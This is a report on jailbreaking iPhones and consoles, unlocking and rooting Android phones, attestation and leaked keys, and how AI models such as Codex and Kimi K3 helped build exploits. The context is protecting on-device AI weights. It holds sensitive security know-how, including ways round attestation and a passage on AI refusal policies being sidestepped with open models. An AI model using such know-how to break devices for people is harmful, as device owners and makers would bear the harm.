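A "rootless" jailbreak does not modify the system partition. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* explains that Dopamine keeps its files and the owner's modifications, known as tweaks, in a separate location. Developers have to adapt their tweaks to this location, but owners can still install them through Sileo and Zebra, which work like app stores.

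Persistent jailbreaks may be possible again. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported on a demonstration of a jailbreak that remained after an update to iOS 27.2.

### Dopamine 3.0 and the missing part

Lars Fröder, the developer known as opa334, released Dopamine 3.0 on 7 August 2026. It was the first jailbreak for iOS 26 and came 326 days after Apple released that system, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). It supports only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 of iOS 26, and only on devices with an A12 or A13 chip. On newer chips it works only with older versions of iOS.

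According to opa334's release notes, *Dopamine 3.0*, the jailbreak can exploit the kernel with either DarkSword or a more reliable alternative called ClearSword. Calif uses the name DarkSword for a leaked exploit kit, so a jailbreak that owners choose to install presumably relies on the same flaw as a tool for attacking them. Dopamine gets past PPL on the A12 and A13 with a new bypass called momentarius. The age of these chips helps the jailbreak in two ways, because they have PPL rather than SPTM and they lack memory tagging.

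| Chip | iPhones | What guards the page tables | Newest iOS that Dopamine 3.0 can jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A12 | XS, XR | PPL | 18.7.1 |
| A13 | 11, second-generation SE | PPL | 26.0.1 |
| A14 | 12 | PPL | 17.3.1 |
| A15 to A17 | 13, 14, 15 | SPTM | 17.3.1 |
| A18 and A19 | 16, 17 | SPTM | None |

The A12 devices that gained an iOS 26 jailbreak are iPads. 凤凰网's *326天！苹果iOS 26终于迎来首款越狱工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the iPhone XS and XR among them, but those phones can't run iOS 26, which requires an iPhone 11 or later.

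opa334 attributes the limit on phones with SPTM to the "lack of an SPTM bypass" for iOS 17.4 and later. Dopamine's own software supports SPTM devices up to test versions of iOS 27, and people can try it on virtual iPhones from the company Corellium, but on a real phone it can't get past the page-table guard. This partly answers Azad's doubt about what such a guard is for, since the lack of a bypass keeps a public jailbreak off several generations of iPhone.

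SPTM doesn't explain every gap in the table. The A14 has the older PPL, but momentarius doesn't support that chip, and the release notes give no reason.

### What the owner of a newer phone can do

Even on an iPhone 11, few owners could use the new jailbreak. Apple had released iOS 26.6 eleven days earlier (*About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6*, 2026). Anyone who had been installing updates was long past 26.0.1, and Apple's server normally prevents a return to an earlier version. A determined iPhone 11 owner could still use usbliter8, which no update can block.

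Dopamine can jailbreak an iPhone 12, 13, 14 or 15 only if the phone still has iOS 17.3.1 or earlier, which means it hasn't been updated since early 2024. It can't jailbreak the iPhone 16 or 17, which have never run a version that old. iClarified (2026), an Apple news site that lists jailbreaks, says that stable public jailbreaks have become much rarer.

Someone who wants to jailbreak a new iPhone therefore has to stop updating it and hope that someone publishes an exploit for that version. The wait may be long, and it leaves the phone exposed to anyone else who knows of a flaw that Apple has since fixed. 凤凰网 advised readers to move to iOS 27 rather than stay on an old version for a jailbreak.

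A new phone may be breakable even when there are no public tools for it. *L’iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !* (Martin, 2026) reported that Calif jailbroke Apple's folding iPhone Duo in October 2026, within hours of its launch, using an SPTM bypass and a sandbox escape. Calif released no tool, and Apple soon responded with an update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

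### Why a model's weights are easier to reach

Newer iPhones may protect an AI model less well than Dopamine's limits suggest. A jailbreaker has to get past SPTM to run unsigned code. But a model's weights are data, and someone who controls the kernel may not need to run unsigned code to copy or alter them.

Steffin and Classen reproduce a map of memory permissions that Sven Peter worked out in 2021 on Apple's M1 chip. The kernel could read page tables but not write to them, and it could both read and write the data of ordinary apps. The permissions have probably changed since, and the M1 has PPL rather than SPTM. But both guards are meant to protect page tables and signed code, so an attacker who controls the kernel can probably still reach a model's weights in an app's memory. The signature on the stored file would remain valid.

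A temporary jailbreak is enough for this, and an altered model will keep running until the phone restarts or the app reloads the original. Memory Integrity Enforcement may therefore matter more to an AI developer than SPTM does, because it acts before the attacker controls the kernel.

Apple has also started to move some sensitive functions into isolated areas, called exclaves, that the kernel cannot reach. One exclave controls the indicator that shows when the camera or microphone is on. An AI model would be better protected in an exclave, but the software that runs the model would have to move there too. That software needs far more code than an indicator does, and an error in any of it could let an attacker in, as the error Azad found in PPL did.

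## Phones that may be unlocked, and services that refuse modified devices

An owner needs a flaw in Apple's software to jailbreak an iPhone, but can turn the lock off on many Android phones. Apps and online services can check whether a phone is still locked, and some refuse to work on one that isn't.

### Turning the lock off

An Android phone's state is either LOCKED or UNLOCKED, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*. A locked phone starts only software signed with a key it trusts. An unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts whatever is installed, signed or not.

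The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* describes the official way to unlock a phone. The owner allows unlocking in the phone's settings, which a thief without the passcode can't reach, then gives the unlock command and accepts a warning. The phone erases the owner's data before it unlocks, so a thief can't get at the files by unlocking it. The project's *Device Integrity*, an older version of Google's rules for phone makers, also requires physical confirmation, which stops malware from unlocking a phone on its own.

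Relocking the phone also erases its data. If someone buys a used phone, locks it and sees no warning at the next start, they can be confident that it is running the maker's software.

Some phones, including Google's Pixels, also let owners add their own public key before relocking the phone. The phone then accepts software signed with either the maker's key or the owner's, and shows a notice whenever it starts a system signed with the owner's. GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, uses this feature, so its users keep verified boot without Google's software. But few devices support it, according to zenfyr.dev's *Bootloader Unlock Wall of Shame*, a campaigner's list of phone makers' policies.

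Verified boot enforces the choices of whoever holds the trusted keys. The maker decides whether the owner can add a key, so verified boot doesn't have to shut the owner out.

### Rooting an unlocked phone

Unlocking a phone doesn't give the owner root access, because the preinstalled Android system still blocks it. Magisk, the best-known tool for getting root access, alters the boot partition, which contains the kernel and the first files Android loads. The altered version starts only because an unlocked phone doesn't require a valid signature. Magisk's program then runs before most of Android and can give root access to any app the owner approves.

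Magisk usually leaves the system's files unchanged in storage and lays altered versions over them, so an app that opens one of these files gets the altered version. An owner with root access could use the same method to make an app load altered AI weights.

App developers responded by searching for traces of Magisk, and people who rooted their phones found ways to hide them. The app is at a disadvantage because all its information comes through a system that the owner controls. A more reliable check needs a part of the phone that the owner doesn't control and a remote computer to evaluate the result.

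### How a phone reports what it started

Remote attestation provides both. Suppose a bank wants to check a customer's phone:

1. The bank's server sends its app a challenge, a nonce like the one in Apple's update system, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware and asks it to create a new pair of keys.
3. The hardware produces a certificate for the new keys. This contains the challenge, the app's identity and the date of the system's last security update. It also records whether the phone is locked and which key verified the operating system.
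4. The hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key, which Android itself can't read. Further certificates link that key to a root key belonging to Google.
5. The app sends all the certificates to the server. The server checks every signature, confirms that the chain ends at Google's root key, looks for the certificates on Google's list of revoked ones, and compares the challenge with the one it sent.
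6. The server decides whether to accept the phone, refuse it or ask the customer for more proof of identity.

The bootloader passes the phone's lock state to the secure hardware before Android starts, and Android can't change it afterwards. An owner with root access can therefore give the app false information but can't forge the signed report.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check the certificates on the phone itself, because a compromised system could falsify the result. It also warns that many phones that launched before Android 7.0 sign a similar-looking certificate with a key that anyone can find in Android's published source code.

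Like verified boot, a genuine report covers only how the phone started. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) showed that an ordinary app could gain root access on locked flagship phones from Samsung and other makers through flaws in code those makers had added. A phone taken over this way can still pass the check. The bank can reduce the risk by refusing phones without recent security updates, but that doesn't help against a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

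### Google's verdicts

Few developers request these reports directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of how Android apps store cryptographic keys, found that apps requested attestation for 0.98% of the keys they created. Google recommends its Play Integrity service instead. Google's servers evaluate the evidence from the phone and send the developer a verdict.

Until 2025 the service relied only partly on secure hardware, and a modified phone could sometimes pass by posing as an older model that lacked it. In May 2025 Google began to require hardware-backed evidence for every verdict on phones with Android 13 or later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the new requirements and estimates how many responses each change would affect:

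| Verdict | What the phone needs | Can an unlocked phone get it? | Responses affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | Attestation hardware, with any operating system | Yes | About 0.4% |
| Device integrity | A locked bootloader and a system that Google has certified | No | About 0.4% |
| Strong integrity | Device integrity plus security updates from the past year | No | About 14.5% |

The large figure for strong integrity comes from the new rule on updates, so it includes many phones whose owners never modified them. Bennett (2025) announced that Microsoft Intune, which employers use to manage staff phones, would enforce the new rule by the end of September 2025. An employee's phone could then fail the check because its maker had stopped issuing updates.

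Play Integrity gives developers a verdict on a phone and leaves it to them whether to block the user. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, and then to check phones at important moments, such as when a user signs in, transfers money or generates AI content. A developer can also respond mildly, for instance by matching players on untrusted phones only with each other.

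Elliott and Lynch, who work for Google, write that apps using Play Integrity have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This figure probably exaggerates the service's effect, because developers who adopt it may take other precautions too, and their apps may differ from the rest in many ways. Google (2024) had already quoted the same figure in December 2024, before the stricter checks became compulsory, so it can't measure what those checks added.

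### Who decides which systems are safe

A phone running GrapheneOS fails the device integrity check even when it is locked and fully updated, because Google hasn't certified the system. GrapheneOS could try to imitate a certified phone, but its developers consider that approach fragile (Rudra, 2026, *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*).

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that apps that require certification are enforcing Google's business interests, because certified systems are the ones that license Google's apps. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest in saying so, but Google's rules give the argument some support. Device integrity sets no deadline for security updates, so a certified phone that hasn't been updated for years can pass, while an up-to-date phone with GrapheneOS can't.

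GrapheneOS wants developers to read the hardware's attestation report themselves. The report identifies the key that verified the operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes a list of its keys for each supported phone. A bank could accept those keys alongside the certified systems. It could also record the key of each customer's phone at first contact and require the same key afterward, a method called pinning, which would stop a forger who has an attestation key from another phone.

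The drawback is that the bank must decide for itself which systems to trust, and update its list whenever new phones come out. Google's certification involves hundreds of compatibility tests, and a small company may well prefer to rely on those. An AI developer would face the same choice. GrapheneOS might protect a model's weights from malware at least as well as a standard phone does, but accepting it means trusting one more organisation's signing key.

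### Attestation keys that leak

Someone who obtains an attestation key can sign a report that describes an unlocked phone as locked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* traces many leaked keys to the phone makers. A keybox is a file containing an attestation key and its certificates. Makers normally encrypt the file so that only one phone's hardware can open it, but Android's test software also accepts unencrypted files, which are convenient during development. If a maker or supplier puts an unencrypted file on phones for sale, anyone who extracts it can load the key into other phones. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keyboxes but relies partly on makers' declarations that they comply.

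One leaked key can affect many people because phones share keys. They share them because banks and game companies could use a permanent key unique to each phone to track its owner. Google's compatibility rules suggest sharing a key among 100,000 phones of a model. Makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install one of these batch keys on each phone during manufacture (Google, 2019).

Revoking a leaked key may therefore cause thousands of unmodified phones to fail the check, but leaving it active lets forgers keep using it. Google finds leaks by analysing attestation reports, watching social media and hearing from researchers, and it typically revokes a key within several days of finding the leak. It may wait longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys, and it also considers how many phones are affected.

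People sell leaked keys online. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that a key commonly lasts a few days to a couple of weeks once it is widely used, and warns that many sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) reports that some people now avoid exposing a key by having one phone answer attestation requests for others.

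The full scale of the problem is hard to measure because Google's public list gives the serial number of each revoked certificate and sometimes a reason, but not how many phones shared the key or how many false reports it signed.

A-SIT Plus doubts that leaked keys are much use to large-scale fraudsters, because they would need a steady supply of keys and can steal more cheaply with phishing messages. The keys are useful to people who modify their own phones, who are the people an AI developer would have to stop.

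Google is replacing factory-installed keys with remote key provisioning. The factory records a public key from each phone's hardware, while the matching private key never leaves the phone. The phone later uses the private key to identify itself to Google's server, which issues it short-lived certificates. Phones no longer share a batch key that could leak, and Google can revoke a single phone. Phones that launch with Android 16 must use this system. Many older phones still have factory keys, so a service has to keep accepting those keys or turn away the phones' owners.

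### Bans from console networks

Console makers have a simpler job, because the same company makes the hardware and runs both the online service and the shop. Hackers who studied the first Nintendo Switch found that each console identifies itself to Nintendo's servers with its own certificate, and that each game cartridge also has its own certificate. If two consoles go online with the same cartridge certificate, at least one of them is probably using a copy.

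In June 2025, within weeks of the Switch 2's launch, Nintendo banned consoles whose owners had used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games. Some owners said they had copied only games they had bought. The owners hadn't altered the console's software, so an attestation report would have shown nothing wrong.

A banned Switch 2 can't use online play or Nintendo's shop, but it still runs games from ordinary cartridges. Some boxed games come on a card that only gives permission to download the game, and a banned console can't download them. The ban applies to the console rather than the owner's account, so someone who buys a banned console second-hand may discover the ban only after paying. The month before the bans, Nintendo had changed its user agreement to let it make modified consoles permanently unusable, but it didn't do that to these consoles.

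Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from its online service in November 2009, as many as a million of them by press estimates. Those consoles could still play copied games offline, so a ban barely affects an owner who plays alone, though it is a serious loss to one who plays mainly against other people online.

### Fewer phones that owners can unlock

Attestation lets a maker leave unlocking available while services turn modified phones away. Several makers have nevertheless restricted unlocking or removed it.

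Xiaomi once let users unlock any number of phones. It then limited them to three a year, and by January 2025 to only one, according to Android Authority's *Yet another company makes flashing custom ROMs more restrictive* (2025). Huawei had already ended unlocking on all its phones. For phones sold in China with Xiaomi software from November 2023 or later, owners also have to apply to unlock through Xiaomi's community app, according to LineageOS, a project that makes an alternative version of Android.

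Samsung's US phones had for years lacked the option to unlock the bootloader. In July 2025 a developer found that Samsung's new One UI 8 software removed the option from phones sold elsewhere too. Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (2025) confirmed that it was missing from a Galaxy Z Fold 7 sold outside the US, though Samsung had not yet commented.

In July 2026, OnePlus added conditions for unlocking the bootloader on phones that run version 16 or later of ColorOS, the software it uses in China. IT之家's *一加调整深度测试 Bootloader 解锁申请条件* (2026) reported that owners need an account at least 60 days old, have to verify their real name with a face scan, and can unlock no more than four phones a year.

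These limits have a reasonable security justification. Once a phone is unlocked, anyone who gets hold of it can install an altered system, and the owner will see the same start-up warning as before. A dishonest reseller could unlock hundreds of phones and add spyware before selling them. OnePlus's limit would hinder such a reseller without affecting most hobbyists. Network operators also have a financial reason to limit unlocking, because a customer who unlocks a subsidised phone may be able to get out of the contract.

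Limits on unlocking mainly harm people with older phones. Android Authority points out that Xiaomi's support for some models is very weak, and that owners have kept such phones safe by installing alternative operating systems. This argument for unlocking is weaker for Samsung's recent flagships, which get seven years of updates. SamMobile's *No more bootloader unlock for you!* (2025) adds that the vast majority of Galaxy owners don't tinker with their software.

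Removing the official way to unlock devices may also lead some of the remaining owners to look for flaws. Microsoft's developer mode had given Xbox One owners less reason to do so.

In November 2026 GrapheneOS accused Google of citing the licence terms for its apps to press phone makers to stay away from the project. Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*, reported that the project also predicted Google would start locking Pixels. Simons had asked Google for comment but reported no reply. Motorola still planned to sell a version of its Signature 27 phone with GrapheneOS, which until then had officially supported only Pixels. If Google did lock Pixels, owners would lose some of the few phones they can relock with their own key.

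### Giving an offline model a reason to connect

Refusing service to modified phones works only if the owner needs the server, so the developer of a model that runs on the phone has to create that need.

It could encrypt the weights and send the decryption key only to phones that pass attestation. An ordinary unlocked phone would then never receive a readable copy. But an owner with a leaked attestation key, or with an exploit that works after a normal start, could get the decryption key, extract the weights and share them.

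The developer could also make the app contact the server every week and stop working if the phone fails the check. This would deter most people, but the instruction to stop is part of the app, and an owner with root access can remove it. Keeping an essential part of the model on the server would be much harder to get around, though the model would no longer work offline.

Otherwise the developer can withhold new versions from modified phones, though this will matter little to owners if rivals offer similar systems without checking for modifications.

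## How long locks last, what breaking them costs, and how AI changed both

A developer who releases a new model every year may be satisfied with a lock that lasts two years. The table shows how long the main consoles and some versions of iOS lasted before their first major public break, and what that break allowed.

| Device or system | Released | Broken | Time | What the break allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
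| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Replacing the start-up program on any unit |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Feb 2007 | 15 months | Unsigned code on early system versions |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Dec 2007 | 13 months | Unsigned code |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 | 38 months | Control of the hypervisor, using a hardware glitch |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Dec 2015 | 25 months | Control of the kernel, enough to run Linux |
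| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Mid-2024 | Over 10 years | Control of one operating system's kernel |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | 13 months | Full control from the boot ROM |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 | 23 months | Control of the kernel on old firmware, but not the hypervisor |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | Oct 2026 | 16 months | Unsigned code until the next restart |
| First iPhone | Jun 2007 | Jul 2007 | Under 2 weeks | Access to the phone's files |
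| iOS 9 | Sep 2015 | Oct 2015 | 28 days | Untethered jailbreak |
| iOS 13 | Sep 2019 | Nov 2019 | 52 days | Tethered jailbreak of the iPhone X and earlier |
| iOS 26 | Sep 2025 | Aug 2026 | 326 days | Jailbreak until restart, on two early versions and two older chips |
| iOS 27 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 | 32 days | Untethered jailbreak of the newest iPhone, shown but not released |

The locks on most of the consoles lasted between one and about three years. The wait for an iPhone jailbreak grew from 28 days for iOS 9 to the 326 days that MacRumors counted for iOS 26, and the later jailbreak did less.

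The figures depend heavily on what counts as a break. Hackers got into the first Switch's browser within two weeks of its launch, and a researcher displayed custom graphics on a Switch 2 within about a day. But nobody has yet publicly broken the Switch 2 in the stricter sense of gaining control from the boot ROM.

The table doesn't include private exploits, such as those that companies sell to governments, so its times are upper limits on how long each lock held. In September 2026, for example, Calif published an analysis of an iOS flaw that attackers were already using.

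The table also can't show whether a lock lasted because it was strong or because few people tried to break it. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners run Linux until 2010, and fail0verflow argued that this had kept skilled hackers from attacking the console.

### What an exploit is worth

Prices are another measure of a lock's strength. When Apple started paying outside researchers for flaws in 2016, it offered at most $200,000. It raised the maximum to $1 million in 2019, and in October 2025 it announced $2 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone remotely without the owner doing anything. Bonuses can bring the total above $5 million, for example if the attack also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features for people at high risk of spyware.

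A jailbreaker needs less than that. Apple raised its maximum bounty from $150,000 to $500,000 for a chain that starts in a sandboxed app and gets past SPTM, the page-table guard on newer iPhones.

Exploit brokers, which buy working attacks and sell them to governments, have advertised higher prices. Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote jailbreak of iOS 9 in 2015 and $2 million for an iPhone attack needing no clicks in 2019. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023. Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024.

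If demand stays the same, a rising price suggests that exploits have become harder to make, which fits the defences Apple has added. But demand has probably grown as more governments buy spyware, and Apple has to compete with brokers for exploits. Advertised prices are also maximums, which may differ from what buyers actually pay. Prices can also stall. In May 2020 Zerodium said it would stop buying several kinds of iOS exploit for a few months because it was receiving so many.

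Brokers pay for secrecy as well as skill, because an exploit loses most of its value once the maker can study and fix it. Higher prices therefore give researchers a reason to sell their work rather than publish it, so public jailbreaks could take longer to appear even if phones were no harder to break. Rewards from the maker can have a similar effect, since a researcher who reports a flaw to Apple helps close it.

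The price of an exploit is also a poor guide to the cost per owner. If a broker's $2 million exploit became public and 3,334 people used it, the cost would be just under $600 each, the limit Chen's team used for the Xbox One. With a million users, it would be $2 each.

### Five days to an exploit for the Mac

In spring 2026, a small team using an AI model built the kind of exploit that Apple's newest memory protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, was supposed to make very expensive to develop. According to Calif, Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and the exploit worked by 1 May. On a Mac with an M5 chip, it went from an ordinary user account to full administrator rights with the protection switched on.

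Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. According to Calif, the model found them quickly because they were of familiar kinds. Getting past a new protection was harder for the model alone, so the team relied on human expertise for that part.

Apple took longer to fix the flaws than Calif took to exploit them. On 27 July, 12 weeks after the exploit first worked, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* reported that fixes were available in macOS 26.6. In the post, Calif described the two flaws and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits before it presented its method on 5 August.

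In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) gave the challenge to an agent running on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. In about 43 hours of active work over five days, the agent worked out how to change chosen values in the Mac's kernel memory and read small amounts of it. It had not gained full administrator rights when the post appeared on 4 August, so it had repeated only part of Calif's work.

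The agent got stuck because macOS moves the kernel to a different place in memory each time it starts. The agent needed an information leak to find the kernel, and the virtual Mac it was using rarely provided one. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but reviewed its progress, sometimes telling it that an approach was a dead end.

This task was easier than Calif's because Calif had already found and explained the flaws. The post's list of protections the agent faced also doesn't include Memory Integrity Enforcement, so the attempt may provide little evidence about that protection. The agent wrote the post, including the assessment that reaching full control required no insight the agent hadn't already shown.

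The agent used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Even at $10 per million, they would cost only $88, not counting the computers and Suiche's time.

The agent's post argues that models from Anthropic or OpenAI would have refused the work. Refusals may well stop some people, but Calif had used an Anthropic model, and two months later a student used an OpenAI tool to help break the Switch 2. Once an open model can do the same work, a company's refusal rules won't stop people who use that model.

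### The newest iPhone

On 16 October 2026, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at the Hexacon conference in Paris. The phone was running iOS 27.0.1, then the latest public version. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reports that the team restarted the phone and unlocked it with its normal passcode. The jailbreak came back without a computer, and the team opened a session with full administrator rights.

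WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) calls the hack the first untethered jailbreak of current Apple hardware since iOS 9. AI models, including some from Anthropic, helped Calif analyse Apple's software and look for flaws, though Calif did not say which models it used.

In one demonstration, opening a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal was enough to start the attack, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. A week later, Calif repeated the jailbreak almost unchanged on the iPhone Duo. Within two weeks of the Paris demonstration, Apple released iOS 27.2, which closed most of the flaws.

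iOS 27.2 did not fix every flaw the jailbreak uses. On 3 November Calif took over an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode and then installed iOS 27.2, and the jailbreak survived. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, explains that the part that keeps the jailbreak in place uses a flaw the update didn't touch. Apple had not fixed it because Calif had not yet sent Apple the details. Nobody had shown whether the attack also works on a phone that already has iOS 27.2.

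This attack requires the phone's user to accept a file over AirDrop, which iPhones normally allow only from contacts. Neither condition would stop an owner who wants a jailbreak.

Owners can't use any of this without a tool, and on 12 November Rechsteiner reported that Calif had no plans to release one. The company may publish a proof of concept, a bare demonstration that other developers could build on. On the day of the Paris talk, Calif promised in *iPhone* (2026) that "everything will be released in due time". A delay would still help Apple, because most phones will probably have the fixes by the time anything is released.

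### What Codex did on the Switch 2

The Switch 2 jailbreak, ns2jb, shows more clearly how a person and an AI divided the work. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes connecting both generations of the Switch to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that it could press the controller buttons and see the screen. When a console crashed, Codex restarted it using a small motor designed to flick light switches.

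Hajhamid first told Codex to get its own code running on the Switch 2. Codex chose to attack the browser and got partway, but failed to get past newer protections such as pointer authentication. Hajhamid then suggested attacking games made for the first Switch. That console lacks pointer authentication, and its games also run on the Switch 2. Codex found a usable flaw in one of them, SmileBASIC 4, which teaches programming. Hajhamid also picked the system service to attack next. The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial work, while Codex made a demonstration mod for *Mario Kart World* in a day.

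Nintendo's older console made this attack easier. An unfixable flaw lets hackers control the first Switch from its boot ROM, so Hajhamid could decrypt its software and use it as a guide to the Switch 2. One copy of Codex could also test the SmileBASIC attack on the old console while another worked on the new one.

The Switch 2 jailbreak lets owners run their own programs and modify games, but they lose it at every restart. Gaming Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026) adds that the jailbreak offers no custom firmware and that copied save files remain encrypted. Parreno's *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (2026) reports that it can't run copied games either. The claim of "record time" is hard to justify, since the first Switch was jailbroken three months faster and more completely.

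Nintendo had apparently removed SmileBASIC from sale by 23 October, Doolan (2026) reported in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*. On 10 November, about three weeks after Hajhamid's post, My Nintendo News' *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak exploit has been patched in new system update* (2026) reported that version 23.5.0 had closed the flaw. Owners who already have SmileBASIC and stay on the old system version can presumably keep using the jailbreak.

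### Does AI make locks fall sooner?

AI almost certainly makes some parts of an attack faster. Five days is a very short time to develop the Mac exploit, and in August Calif described two attacks it had made in four hours that took over Macs remotely. Rechsteiner reports that the team claims an unreleased OpenAI model can help it build iPhone attacks within hours.

It is harder to show that the locks would have lasted longer without AI. Calif employs some of the most experienced people in the field, and nobody has measured how long the same team would have taken without AI. The company also sells AI security services, so it benefits when its AI-assisted work looks impressive. People rarely write up failed attempts, which makes the successes look more typical than they are. Codex did not break the Switch 2's browser on its own, and Kimi K3 did not finish the Mac exploit.

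AI has so far clearly reduced the time experts need to break a lock, but its effect on what ordinary owners can do is much less certain. iOS 27 was broken after 32 days, far sooner than iOS 26, but the iOS 27 break was a demonstration by a professional team, while the one for iOS 26 was a tool that owners could install. When Calif gave its demonstrations, no public tool could yet jailbreak an iPhone 18 Pro.

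Owners who stay on old software may see AI's effect sooner. In spring 2026, Calif compared Apple's updates with earlier versions to find flaws Apple had quietly fixed, and published an autonomous analysis of a kernel flaw Apple had already patched. If AI can turn a fix into an exploit quickly, jailbreakers may be able to use each update to work out how to attack the version before it.

### Can makers find the flaws first?

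The same tools can help a maker. Calif said in July that it had reported 38 flaws to Apple since March. According to AppleBülteni, Apple credits Calif, together with Claude and Anthropic Research, in its iOS 27 notes for finding two bugs that could crash the system. Those bugs have no known link to the jailbreak. Apple can also search all of its own source code before release, when a fix doesn't depend on customers installing an update.

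The maker would need to be very thorough, as a simple example shows. Suppose a jailbreak needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has four flaws. If attackers have an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, their chance of finding at least one in a given layer is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. Their chance of finding at least one in every layer is 0.9375³, or about 82%.

If the maker removes three of the four flaws in each layer, the attackers' chance of success falls to 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if better AI raises their chance of finding each remaining flaw to 90%, their chance of success is 0.9³, or 73%. Removing most of the flaws can therefore achieve little if the attackers' tools improve too. Removing every flaw in just one layer would stop this kind of attack.

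The calculation assumes that the maker can fix whatever it finds, but it can't fix a boot ROM flaw in phones it has already sold. Even if Apple had used AI to find the usbliter8 flaw in 2025, its customers' A12 and A13 phones would have remained vulnerable.

AI may help chip makers most before a chip goes into production. Boot ROMs are small, so a maker could have AI models search every line, or help engineers prove that the code follows its specification. Once the chip is made, the code stays the same for the life of the device, while the models available to attackers keep improving. A developer who puts an AI model on a phone for ten years has to expect attackers to search that phone's boot ROM with whatever tools are available in the tenth year.

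## How many owners break the lock, and what the law adds

A jailbreak that anyone can download may still attract few users. Nobody has a complete count of modified devices, so estimates come from sources that cover only some of them, such as a developer who can count their own users or a security company that can check its customers' phones.

### Estimates from 2009 to now

The best early figures for iPhones come from Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken devices, and could count the devices that connected to it. The developers of CyanogenMod, a free alternative version of Android, counted users who agreed to be included. The recent figures come from DoveRunner, which sells security software for apps.

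| Date | Devices | Share modified | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | iPhone and iPod touch | About 10% | 4 million Cydia users, 40 million devices |
| 2009 | Xbox 360 | Up to about 5% | Press estimate of a million bans, 20 million members of the online service |
| 2013 | All iOS devices | About 5% | 23 million Cydia users, 500 million devices sold |
| 2013 | Android | About 1% | 10 million CyanogenMod users, 1 billion devices activated |
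| 2025–26 | iPhones used for work | 0.04% | DoveRunner |
| 2025–26 | Android phones used for work | 0.25% | DoveRunner |

The two figures for 2013 are probably too low. Each is the number of current users divided by the number of devices ever sold or activated, including discarded ones. The Android figure also leaves out everyone who rooted their phone but kept the maker's system. The Xbox figure is even less reliable. Microsoft never confirmed the number of bans, could catch only consoles that went online, and counted members rather than consoles.

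Averages also hide large differences between countries. Umeng, a Chinese company whose software measured app use, reported that around a third of iOS devices in China were jailbroken in early 2013 and about 13% by the end of the year.

DoveRunner's figures probably understate the share of all phones that are modified. Many employers ban modified phones, so an employee who roots a phone may not use it for work, or may use a tool that hides the change. Employers have some reason for the ban, since Zimperium (2025), another security company, reported 3.5 times as many malware attacks on rooted Android phones as on others.

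DoveRunner's sample also seems to include an unusually high share of iPhones. It gives a rate of about 0.1% for all phones together. If that figure is exact, about 71% of the phones are iPhones, because 0.71 × 0.04% + 0.29 × 0.25% is roughly 0.1%. Worldwide, about 70% of phones run Android.

Jailbreaking has become much rarer, but the samples differ too much to show by how much. Even a tiny share can be a lot of people, since 0.25% of the around three billion Android devices in use would be 7.5 million. A bank can refuse those phones, but an AI developer has to worry about even one owner who copies the weights.

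### Why fewer people do it

Information Security Buzz and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rooted Devices 250 Times More Vulnerable to Compromise* both attribute the decline to stricter security and the customisation options that makers have added. Another likely reason is that a modified device can lose access to banking apps or online play.

Jailbreaking used to be easier. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, recalls that it was almost a rite of passage for enthusiasts in the late 2000s, when a tool called JailbreakMe could jailbreak a device from a web page. Demand was still high in 2013, when owners jailbroke nearly seven million devices in the four days after the tool evasi0n came out.

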